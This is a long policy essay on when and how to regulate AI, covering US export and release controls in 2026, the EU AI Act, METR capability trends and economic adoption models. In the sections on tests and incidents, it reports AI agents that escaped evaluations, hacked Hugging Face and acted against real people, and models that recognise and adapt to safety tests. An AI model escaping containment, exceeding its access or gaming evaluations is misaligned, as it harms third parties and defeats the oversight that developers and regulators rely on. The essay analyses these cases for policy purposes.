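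OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, because the government had asked it to limit the release. Altman told employees that releasing models this way was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July.

By August officials had drafted the framework that the June order called for, but they refused to publish it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only companies that might take part would know the details. When they refused, OpenAI had just confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed three similar incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that five Democratic senators had complained of an "unpredictable approach". In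 September a coalition asked Trump to release the framework, in a letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

On 29 September the White House announced a voluntary accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised it as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord had no deadlines until the companies agreed to some on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee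 meeting on compliance.

A company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract, and, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If they publish their findings, the accord could produce evidence that officials have lacked since January 2025, but the government will have little more evidence than before if the auditors report only to the companies.

### Whether Washington now licenses AI models

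Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing. He made the argument for the Center in August and again on the legal website Lawfare in October. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, a White House official told CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for ..." and that companies take part voluntarily.

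A licensing system requires a company to get permission before it acts and punishes it for acting without permission. The law treated Anthropic this way in June. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains that the Commerce Department used a rule that lets it tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. The department's authority to do this is doubtful, because somebody who sends a question to Fable over the internet never receives the model itself, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain".

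OpenAI was under no such legal requirement. Conner infers that the company held back GPT-5.6 because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, and cites a report that the administration later gave a "green light" for the full launch. This inference is plausible but not certain, because a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models.

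The government's control also appears to have gone beyond these two launches. CNBC reported in July, citing sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit approval for which partners get early access to their models. Conner is also not alone in using the word "licensing". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much friendlier to the technology industry, describes the June order as, in practice, an involuntary preapproval system.

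The official line is accurate about the June order, which expressly states that it creates no licensing requirement. But it is misleading about what happened that summer, when two leading developers could not release their best models as they wished until officials agreed. It is less clear whether this is now a lasting system. Conner (2026) acknowledges in *The Many Open Questions* that even which models the framework covers is unsettled.

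The administration restricted models before anyone had shown serious harm, as critics of wait-and-see had asked, but it did so without a public standard or a right of appeal. Clinton's order on cost-benefit analysis covers rules of general application, but the administration had refused to write regulations, and a letter to one company is not such a rule. Nobody therefore had to show that switching off a product with hundreds of millions of users would do more good than harm.

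This discretion also means officials could favour one company over its competitors, a risk Stigler would have recognised. Conner imagines a president approving a model from a firm in which his family has invested while blocking a rival's. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June letter had more to do with this fight than with the model. There is no proof of that, but outsiders could have checked if there had been a published standard. Some in the industry began to miss Biden's rules, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

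### Europe and China

The European Union has written rules for AI but postponed applying many of them. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it became law in August 2024. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Neither the bans nor the requirements depend on anyone having been harmed.

The Act's history partly supports the case for waiting. The 2021 draft contained almost nothing about general-purpose models, and legislators had to add rules for them during negotiations, as chatbots became popular. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying most of these rules until December 2027, and some until August 2028.

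The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. For the first year, the Commission could not punish developers who ignored the rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

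Europe's delays differ from Britain's because Europe has already put the duties into law. A company that designs a recruitment system in 2026 knows roughly what the AI Act will require of it, even if the compliance date changes. But it may spend money preparing for requirements that legislators later soften.

China has acted early with narrower rules and postponed a general law. It regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022 and deepfakes in January 2023. Its rules for public generative AI services took effect in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT appeared. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Much of the purpose is political control of information, so China's speed is weak evidence about market failure. But Chinese companies went on to build some of the world's strongest open models under these rules,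 though they might have done even better without them. This undermines the claim that regulation must wait until a technology has settled down.

### Who still defends waiting

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a conference in San Francisco that market forces were already managing the risks of AI. "We don't need any new laws, we don't need new regulations," he said (Ingham, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*). He thought companies should move as fast as they could, but pause if they felt a system was not under control, and decide for themselves not to release dangerous products.

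Huang sells chips to AI developers, so he has a stake in the answer. His argument also goes further than the wait-and-see approach of the Productivity Commission and the Clinton administration, which both accepted that rules might become necessary. He expects companies to have enough reason to stop on their own.

Whether they do depends on who would bear the loss. Shavell's point about firms applies here, because a developer that expects to pay for only part of the harm it causes may release a dangerous model even if everyone there is honest and understands the risk. Huang's view is much more convincing for failures that hurt a company's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere.

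Others defend restraint on grounds of competition with China. Loesel, of the free-market James Madison Institute, praised the administration in May for resisting the government's usual urge to intervene in new technologies. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model that matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent test. David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, responded that America would lose the race if "we bog ourselves down", The Next Web reported. This is a real drawback of regulating alone, and American rules cannot stop an attacker from using a Chinese model. But it would be as good a reason not to regulate after an accident as it is today, so it supports international agreement or permanent restraint better than it supports waiting.

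Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a middle course in an open letter a few days before Huang spoke. He wanted the leading developers to set safety standards together, with a narrow exemption from antitrust law to let them discuss the standards. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, called this a "cartel by any other name". The objection is serious because firms can also use an agreement to delay unsafe models to delay competition, and those that write the standards can choose ones that smaller rivals cannot afford. The early neoliberals wanted the state to outlaw such agreements in advance and would have shared Gomez's suspicion.

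Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under Obama, rejects self-regulation more generally. *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, his September article for Brookings, is about how to make AI laboratories take decisions in the public interest. In 2023 he had already called for a new federal agency with flexible, risk-focused rules, partly because he thought ordinary rulemaking was too slow for AI. The Clinton administration started from the same observation about speed in 1997, but took it as a reason to hold off instead of building a faster regulator.

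## Whether AI moves too fast to wait for evidence of harm

Wheeler's complaint that rulemaking is too slow is one of several arguments people have made since 2023 for regulating AI before it does serious harm. Other people argue that nobody will produce the evidence governments are waiting for, or that some harms will be irreversible by the time anyone sees them. These arguments need separate tests, because speed matters little when harm is easy to undo, and even a slow technology can do permanent damage.

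### How far AI gets before a law takes effect

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives them a large set of mostly software tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same work. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long those people need, that it completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

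Suppose a legislature needs 24 months to get from the first clear evidence of harm to a law in force:

24 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 6.7 doublings, and 2^6.7 ≈ 100

If the trend continued, a law written in response to models that can do 27-hour tasks would take effect when models could do 2,700-hour tasks, each more than a year of full-time work for one person.

The hundredfold figure is sensitive to the doubling time. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, about one doubling every seven months, horizons would grow only elevenfold in two years. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler posted on LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But even a 10% error in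 the 3.6-month doubling time would put the two-year increase anywhere between about 67-fold and 170-fold.

A hundredfold increase in task length also does not make a model a hundred times more capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

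The tasks are also unrepresentative of most work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. This gap is too large to ignore, though some of it may come from how Naam converted one index into another.

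For a regulator, the main limitation of METR's measurements is that they cover ability, not harm. Being able to write longer programs does not make a chatbot that gives bad tax advice a hundred times more harmful, but a model that breaks into computers might become that much more harmful if handling longer tasks let it carry out whole attacks unaided.

Delay does far more damage when a harm grows quickly than when it stays constant. Suppose a harm does 1 unit of damage in the month when people first notice it, and a law takes 24 months to come into force. If the monthly damage stays the same, the total over that period is 24 units. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the total is about 520 units, almost 70% of it in the last six months. A government that feared such growth could prevent most of the damage by getting its law into force in 18 months, for example by drafting it in advance and specifying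 what would trigger it.

The 24-month lag is not fixed either. Newsom signed California's SB 53 a year after vetoing its predecessor, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models with only a letter. The lag argument is strongest for harms that grow with AI capability and that only a new statute can stop.

### Why speed is also a reason to hold back

Fast change can make an early rule obsolete, as the Clinton administration argued about the internet in 1997. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest AI time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for a new model, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra already thought the forecast was much too low. If a specialist's forecast can be wrong within two months, a legislator who writes a specific level of AI ability into a statute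 is unlikely to do better.

Detailed rules written later would become outdated as quickly as detailed rules written now. A duty to report serious accidents becomes outdated much more slowly because it does not depend on what models can do.

Legislators can also let regulators update a rule. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) found in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that the main American, European and Chinese frameworks all allowed for revision, but did not specify what information should lead to one. For example, it is unclear what the EU would have to learn before adding a use of AI to its high-risk list. Kolt et al. don't consider this necessarily a defect, since nobody can list every contingency. But this omission leaves officials free to keep postponing a revision, as the Clinton administration's open-ended promise to monitor electronic payments did.

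### Evidence that nobody has to produce

Opponents of California's SB 1047 argued in 2024 that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. The same year, seventeen researchers proposed a more careful standard, which asked for strong evidence only for "highly committal" policies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent the required evidence from being gathered if governments also apply it to rules meant to produce evidence.

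They argue that the existing evidence is incomplete in ways that favour inaction. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in early 2023, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report that other developers could have learned from. Researchers can easily test whether a model makes openly racist statements, but subtler bias is harder to measure, so they may underestimate it. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

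Anthropic provided a clearer example in November 2026. It gave METR unusual access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, but kept the right to remove confidential information from the published results. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main finding, which outsiders cannot check, as a rough doubling of the earlier rate of progress, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times.

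Anthropic said that the details could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and it is why voluntary publication won't solve the problem. A regulator could require developers to submit the evidence in confidence.

Liability can make evidence of harm scarcer. A firm that expects lawsuits has a reason not to write down its engineers' concerns, because a court may later read them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about this. A duty to document risks would remove much of the advantage of not recording them.

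Firms do not seem to fill the gap in evidence when agencies ask for public comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in submissions of the same length, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. This somewhat eases the concern that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. But firms can offer more than citations, and they can also influence officials in private meetings.

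### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the evidence dilemma

Industries have asked for more evidence in the past. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and the physicist Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. They place both quotations beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress against SB 1047, and the three passages are hard to tell apart. They also point out that five of the seventeen researchers had business affiliations that their article did not list. The article later added a general note that some affiliations were missing.

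These precedents show how firms can misuse a reasonable request for better evidence, but not that today's request is unreasonable. Casper and colleagues chose debates in which the danger turned out to be real. Someone who asked for better evidence that saccharin was harmful would have made much the same request, and would have been right to do so.

Tobacco is also a weaker parallel than it looks. In 1964 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was resisting existing evidence. The evidence for an AI catastrophe consists of laboratory tests, near misses and theory. Climate change is a closer match, because scientists predicted the damage before they could measure it clearly, so they knew what to look for.

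The International AI Safety Report, a January 2025 review by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger proof may leave society unprepared. The experts pointed to two partial solutions: agreeing in advance on measures that take effect when new evidence of risk appears, or requiring developers to show that a model is safe before they release it.

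*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* separates two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and a shortage of evidence can be a good reason to postpone it. Process regulation governs how developers do their work, for example by making them register large models, assess risks, report accidents and protect whistleblowers. A shortage of evidence is a reason to adopt these rules sooner. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute to study AI. California, New York and Illinois have since required several others.

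This seems the strongest argument against simply waiting, because it accepts the sceptics' premise that officials know too little. It is less convincing about the burden on developers. Casper and colleagues call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" next to the possible harm from AI, which is fair for registration but less so for an independent audit that a small developer must repeat every year. They also argue that if reporting leads to heavier regulation, it will be because the evidence persuaded people. That is how it should work, but Friedman's example of the railway commission suggests that an agency may look for new tasks whatever the evidence shows.

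### Models that suspect a test

Governments need not wait for accidents if tests reveal danger first, but models are getting better at recognising tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also finds its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

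A model that suspects a test does not necessarily behave differently. But if it does, a good result becomes much less informative. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A test catches 90% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. After a pass, the probability of danger should fall to

0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

If dangerous models detect the test half the time and behave well when they do, the test catches only 45% of them, and a model that passes still has a 12% chance of being dangerous. If they detect it 96% of the time, that chance rises to 19%, so officials learn almost nothing from a pass.

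Volkswagen's engineers exploited emissions tests in a similar way, by writing software that detected a test and cut pollution until it was over. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026), published in Issues in Science and Technology, uses this example and points out that an AI model could learn to do the same without anybody intending it, because developers train models to score well. The article also cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that methods for monitoring models after release were much less developed than methods for testing them beforehand.

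This weakens wait-and-see, because a government that waits for a failed test may wait too long. It weakens licensing at least as much, because a regulator would approve dangerous models that passed. A failed test is still informative under both systems. The less a government can trust a pass, the more it has to rely on precautions that work even if it is wrong about the model, such as limiting what an AI agent can access.

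### Harms that spread and models that nobody can recall

Kolt and colleagues argue that the case for acting can get weaker as evidence accumulates, as well as stronger, as officials who wait expect. Closing a border may stop an epidemic when there are few cases and little information, but it achieves much less once the disease is widespread and doctors understand it. They regard AI as a complex system, one with many interacting parts in which a small fault can have very large effects. Thousands of products may depend on the same underlying model, so one flaw in it can affect all of them at once. They therefore want governments to be able to act early and on a large scale, and to set thresholds for intervention with rare disasters in mind.

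The epidemic comparison shows that delay can make a rule useless, but not that this is true of AI. Health officials facing a new virus usually know from earlier outbreaks how viruses spread, whereas nobody has watched a comparable AI failure spread from one industry to the next. Dependence on a single model can also make a failure easier to contain, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can repair every product at once or switch the model off, as Anthropic did in June.

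A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the numbers set in training that make the model work. Anyone can copy the weights, run the model privately and remove its safeguards. But publication also has large benefits, since outside researchers can study the model and small firms can build on it without paying a larger rival. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government monitor open models instead of restricting them, and prepare to act if the evidence changed.

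Monitoring is worth less for a model whose weights are published than for one that stays on the developer's computers. In the earlier two-period example, acting at once costs 10 and waiting costs 8 + 4*r*, where *r* is the chance that nobody can stop the harm later. For a hosted model that the developer can switch off, *r* may be close to zero, so waiting costs about 8 and is the better choice. For published weights, *r* is close to one, so waiting costs about 12 and acting at once is better, although the chance of harm is the same.

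Monitoring existing open models can still help officials decide about the next one, but weights that have been published cannot be recalled. A developer could get most of the same information by offering a new model only as a hosted service for some months, then publishing the weights if nothing serious had happened. The benefits of open weights would arrive later, and an American rule requiring this delay would not bind Chinese developers. But the delay would keep open the option of withdrawing the model, which is lost once the weights are published.

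### Whether the incidents of 2026 were market failures

The AI agents that hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, had escaped from an OpenAI test. Anthropic's incidents also began in tests, as did one at Britain's AI Security Institute. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), staff gave agents internet access during a test of hacking ability, to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people.

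These incidents satisfy the strict form of wait-and-see, which requires only observed harm. It is less clear whether they show a market failure. Hugging Face was not a party to OpenAI's test, so any harm it suffered from the intrusion was an externality. But the two companies are identifiable and can negotiate or go to court, and Coase thought government was least necessary in such cases. The case for government action would be stronger if an agent harmed thousands of small firms that never learned where the attack had come from.

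A market failure also requires that developers took too little care because the harm would fall on other people. The British incident is evidence against assuming this. The Institute sells nothing and has no competitors, yet it made the same kind of mistake, so these mistakes probably happened partly because nobody understood how the agents would behave. Competition may matter more after an incident. The Institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By October it could resume most of its work. A company that expects a rival to release a model next month has less reason to stop for that long.

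The incidents therefore support rules on how developers contain and report their tests much more strongly than they support a general licensing requirement for AI. They also happened before anyone sold the system, so a government that watches only products on the market would have learned of them late, and only because the organisations chose to disclose them.

### What waiting has in its favour

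In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will arrive more slowly than its abilities improve. They distinguish inventing a method from building useful products with it, and both from the slower process of people and organisations adopting those products. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Hospitals and banks have good reason to be as slow with AI, and existing safety rules slow them further. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society has much more time to respond than METR's chart suggests.

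Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust forecasts of catastrophe. Casper and colleagues quote them on the risk from human-level AI: "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from whatever happens. For example, a company can defend itself against fraudulent emails with better filters, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Trying to restrict powerful models to a few firms may make society more fragile, because a failure at one of them would then affect everybody.

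This is a persuasive account of hospitals, banks and most other employers. It fits attackers less well, since a criminal doesn't need a safety review or a new factory layout. It also doesn't cover the agents that left their tests, because they did harm before anyone had adopted them. Resilience is a policy that governments have to fund and start early. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to gather evidence now, including with incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, so their position is closer to that of Casper and colleagues than it appears from the argument over forecasts.

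*Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (October 2026), by a software engineer who publishes as prof serious, argues against rules for speculative harms. It warns, as Hayek did, that a rule based on a guess can stop the experiments that would have tested the guess. Engineers also design around a rule while a technology is young, and the design may survive after legislators repeal the rule. Officials who have passed an ambitious law may give less attention to ordinary problems.

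The point about design is the most original, because it shows how an early rule can have irreversible effects even if the rule is easy to repeal. The light-water nuclear reactor is an earlier example of a design that outlasted the reasons for choosing it. The author instead proposes an observatory with access to data, reports of accidents and near misses, and a direct route to authorities that can quickly change or restrict a system. It would act on tests and near misses "before people suffer harm". This is much stricter than what many governments call waiting, and it would need its own law because few firms would hand over such data voluntarily.

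Existing law is another reason to hold back from new rules. Fraud, discrimination and negligence are already illegal, whether or not the offender uses AI. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) adds that "AI" covers many different things, and that a single regime would obscure their differences. For example, a biased hiring tool and a model that finds software flaws have little in common that a regulator could base a single set of rules on.

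Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, reply that relying on old laws builds up a debt. They borrow the idea from programming, where a shortcut taken to finish on time makes every later feature harder to add. One of their examples is the use of export controls against Anthropic. They blame earlier shortcuts for the lack of rules on data, cloud computing and online platforms, which AI now depends on.

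They are right that an export law is poorly suited to judging a chatbot. But debt can be worth taking on, as they acknowledge for programmers, and a government that does not yet understand a problem may do better with an imperfect old law than an imperfect new one. Existing law works best when someone can identify the harm and the person responsible, and it can do little about a developer that does not disclose its evidence.

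Delaying a useful product also does harm. Suppose an AI system for hospitals would save 1,000 lives a year, and a safety review would delay it by six months. During the delay, 500 people would die whom the system would have saved. If there is a 5% chance of a serious flaw that the review would find, the review is worth doing only if that flaw would have killed more than 10,000 people before hospitals noticed. A two-week review with the same chance of finding the flaw would lead to about 40 deaths, so it would be worth doing if the flaw would have killed more than about 800 people.

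If progress is fast and each new model is much more useful than the last, a six-month delay also loses more benefits than it would if progress were slow. Anyone who uses METR's doubling time to show that harms may grow quickly has to accept that benefits may too. The case for delaying a product then depends on whether its harms are harder to reverse than the loss of its benefits. They often are for published model weights, but rarely for a hospital's scheduling software.

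### Settling the dispute by measurement

In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, published by the Wharton business school in November, Esmer and Ozel (2026) propose a standardised, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms. Such a system would help resolve much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor expect harms to appear slowly enough for society to adapt, and regular measurement could show whether they are right about fraud, discrimination or medical errors.

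Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, warns that a basic measurement problem could undermine the new reporting laws. A count of incidents doesn't show whether a system is becoming safer unless we also know how much people use it. Suppose people report 50 dangerous answers from health chatbots in one year and 200 in the next, while the number of conversations rises from 1 million to 10 million. The count quadruples, but the chatbots become safer because the rate falls from 50 per million to 20. Only the companies know how many conversations took place, so a reporting law has to require them to disclose that number too.

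A measure can also lose its value once firms know that regulators depend on it. Gasser and his co-authors, in Issues in Science and Technology, want every major test to expire unless someone confirms that it still tracks real harm. They would use several measures and evaluators with different incentives, so that a company could not satisfy them all by improving one score.

Measurement works best for harms that are frequent and small enough to count. The rate of a rare catastrophe can't be measured before one happens, and years without one prove little. For those risks, the two sides would have to agree beforehand which test results or near misses should lead to action, but they have not agreed whether the incidents of 2026 were enough.

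## Economic models of adopting AI while learning about its harms

Since 2023 economists have built several models of how fast a society should adopt AI while still learning whether the technology is dangerous. Unlike the older work on option value, which mostly dealt with a single decision such as whether to build a road, these models deal with a technology that keeps improving and spreads gradually. The policies they support range from slowing AI down for decades to speeding it up, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of a harm and whether they can undo it.

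### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024, first circulated in 2023), Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after finding that pupils learn less with them.

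Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming. In learning by waiting, each year without one makes people more confident that the technology is safe, and their confidence grows at the same rate whether one sector uses it or all do.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | How well the new technology suits the sector | 1 |
| e^(−q) | Quality of the old technology as a share of the new | 0.5 |
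| ρ | Yearly discount rate | 5% |
| gO | Yearly growth of the old technology's quality | 1% |
| gN | Yearly growth of the new technology's quality | 3% or 4% |
| μ | Probability that a disaster is coming at all | 0.1 |
| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if it is coming | 10% |
| η | Chance that a sector cannot switch back | 0.5 |
| d | Yearly damage in the sector after a disaster | Differs by sector |

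All amounts are per unit of the new technology's quality. A sector that switches gains α − e^(−q) a year, which is 0.5 here. Its chance of getting stuck in any year is about μλη, or 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005.

A stuck sector gives up the old technology's output for good, which is worth e^(−q)/(ρ − gO) today, or 12.5. It also suffers a net loss of d − α every year. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows with the technology's abilities, so the whole stream of losses is worth (d − α)/(ρ − gN). The sector should switch only if the yearly gain is larger than the expected loss:

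α − e^(−q) > μλη × [e^(−q)/(ρ − gO) + (d − α)/(ρ − gN)]

Solving for d gives a threshold L. Sectors with damage below L should switch, and the others should wait:

L = α + (ρ − gN) × [(α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − gO)]

If the new technology improves by 3% a year, this is

L = 1 + 0.02 × (0.5/0.005 − 0.5/0.04) = 1 + 0.02 × 87.5 = 2.75

At 4% a year, the 0.02 becomes 0.01 and L falls to 1.875. In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage is evenly distributed across sectors, from 1 to 5. Then 44% of sectors should switch in the slower case and 22% in the faster one.

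A technology that improves faster can spread more slowly because the loss from getting stuck with it is larger. The gain from switching this year is 0.5 at either growth rate, but a net loss that starts at 1 a year has a present value of 50 if it grows at 3% and 100 if it grows at 4%. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of them.

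The threshold rises with each year that passes without a disaster. After about seven and a half such years, μ would fall from 0.1 to 0.05. Even if the new technology were still only twice as good as the old one, L would then be 4.75 in the slower case, and 94% of sectors should have switched. Adoption therefore starts slowly and speeds up. Acemoglu and Lensman's own numbers include a 20% chance of disaster and two technologies that start out equally good. With these numbers, they find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

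The result about growth doesn't always hold. Faster growth also widens the gap in quality between the two technologies, and for a time this can outweigh the effect on damage. If the damage in a sector is smaller than the technology's output there, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The same is true if the damage doesn't grow with the technology's abilities, as Acemoglu and Lensman show in their *Online Appendix* (2024). They argue that many of the feared harms from AI do grow with its abilities. This is plausible for cyberattacks and disinformation but less so for a biased recruitment tool, which can reject the same people however capable it is.

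The formula also works only if gN is below ρ. Otherwise the future benefits add up to infinity and the comparison is meaningless. Anyone who expects AI to raise growth to 10% or 20% a year therefore needs a much higher discount rate to use the formula.

### Taxes and bans by sector

A firm that bears only part of the damage will switch too early. If γ is the part it bears, the tax that corrects this is

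Tax = μλη × (d − γ)/(ρ − gN)

for each unit of the new technology's quality. Take a sector where d is 4, γ is 2 and the technology grows at 3%. The firm expects to lose 0.005 × (12.5 + 50) ≈ 0.31 a year by switching, which is less than its gain of 0.5, so it switches. Society expects to lose 0.81. A tax of 0.005 × 2/0.02 = 0.5 brings the firm's expected loss up to society's, and the firm waits. If no disaster comes, growing confidence lowers the tax faster than growing abilities raise it, by about 6% a year at first.

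This instrument applies before a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman set aside taxes imposed afterward, partly because they may not be credible. Such a tax would not cause any firm to switch back, since the firms able to do so will already have switched.

The difficulty is that each sector needs its own tax, because a single rate delays adoption without changing which sectors adopt first. The sectors that bear the least damage themselves will go first, and they may be the most dangerous to everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of social media companies, which might profit from disinformation that was disastrous for democracy. They therefore also consider banning the technology for some years in the sectors where it could do the most harm, while letting the others adopt it. They prove that some version of this policy, which they call a regulatory sandbox, is always better than leaving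 firms alone, provided every firm bears less than the full damage. The EU's list of high-risk uses is a rough example of such a policy.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find another problem with taxes, which is that a regulator cannot set the right one because developers disagree about how risky their systems are and it cannot see what each of them believes. They propose that the regulator first decide whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial, and then use the results of the trial to release or withdraw it. The regulator needs to know less beforehand than it would to set a tax, but this approach works only if the trial is informative.

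### Learning by doing

Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might teach people about the risks, but they leave this out of their main model. This omission is the first objection in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a Marginal Revolution blog post about their working paper. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, then worked out what happens if people can learn about harm only by using the technology.

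His model has two periods. In the first, a share x of the economy adopts AI. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, with probability μ, also does damage d in each period. Second-period benefits count δ times as much as first-period benefits. If AI is harmful, the regulator finds out with probability x, which ranges from zero with no adoption to one with full adoption.

Take b = 1, d = 4, δ = 0.9 and a 20% chance of harm. If the regulator can reverse adoption, full adoption in the first period is worth

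b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b = 1 − 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.92

If the regulator holds back for one period, nobody learns anything, so it would then adopt blindly in the second. The payoff would be 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, much less than from full adoption.

It can even be right to adopt AI when the expected damage is greater than the benefit. Without learning, the regulator should refuse AI once the chance of harm is above b/d, or 25%. With learning, full adoption is worthwhile as long as

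μ ≤ (1 + δ)b/(d + δb) = 1.9/4.9 ≈ 0.39

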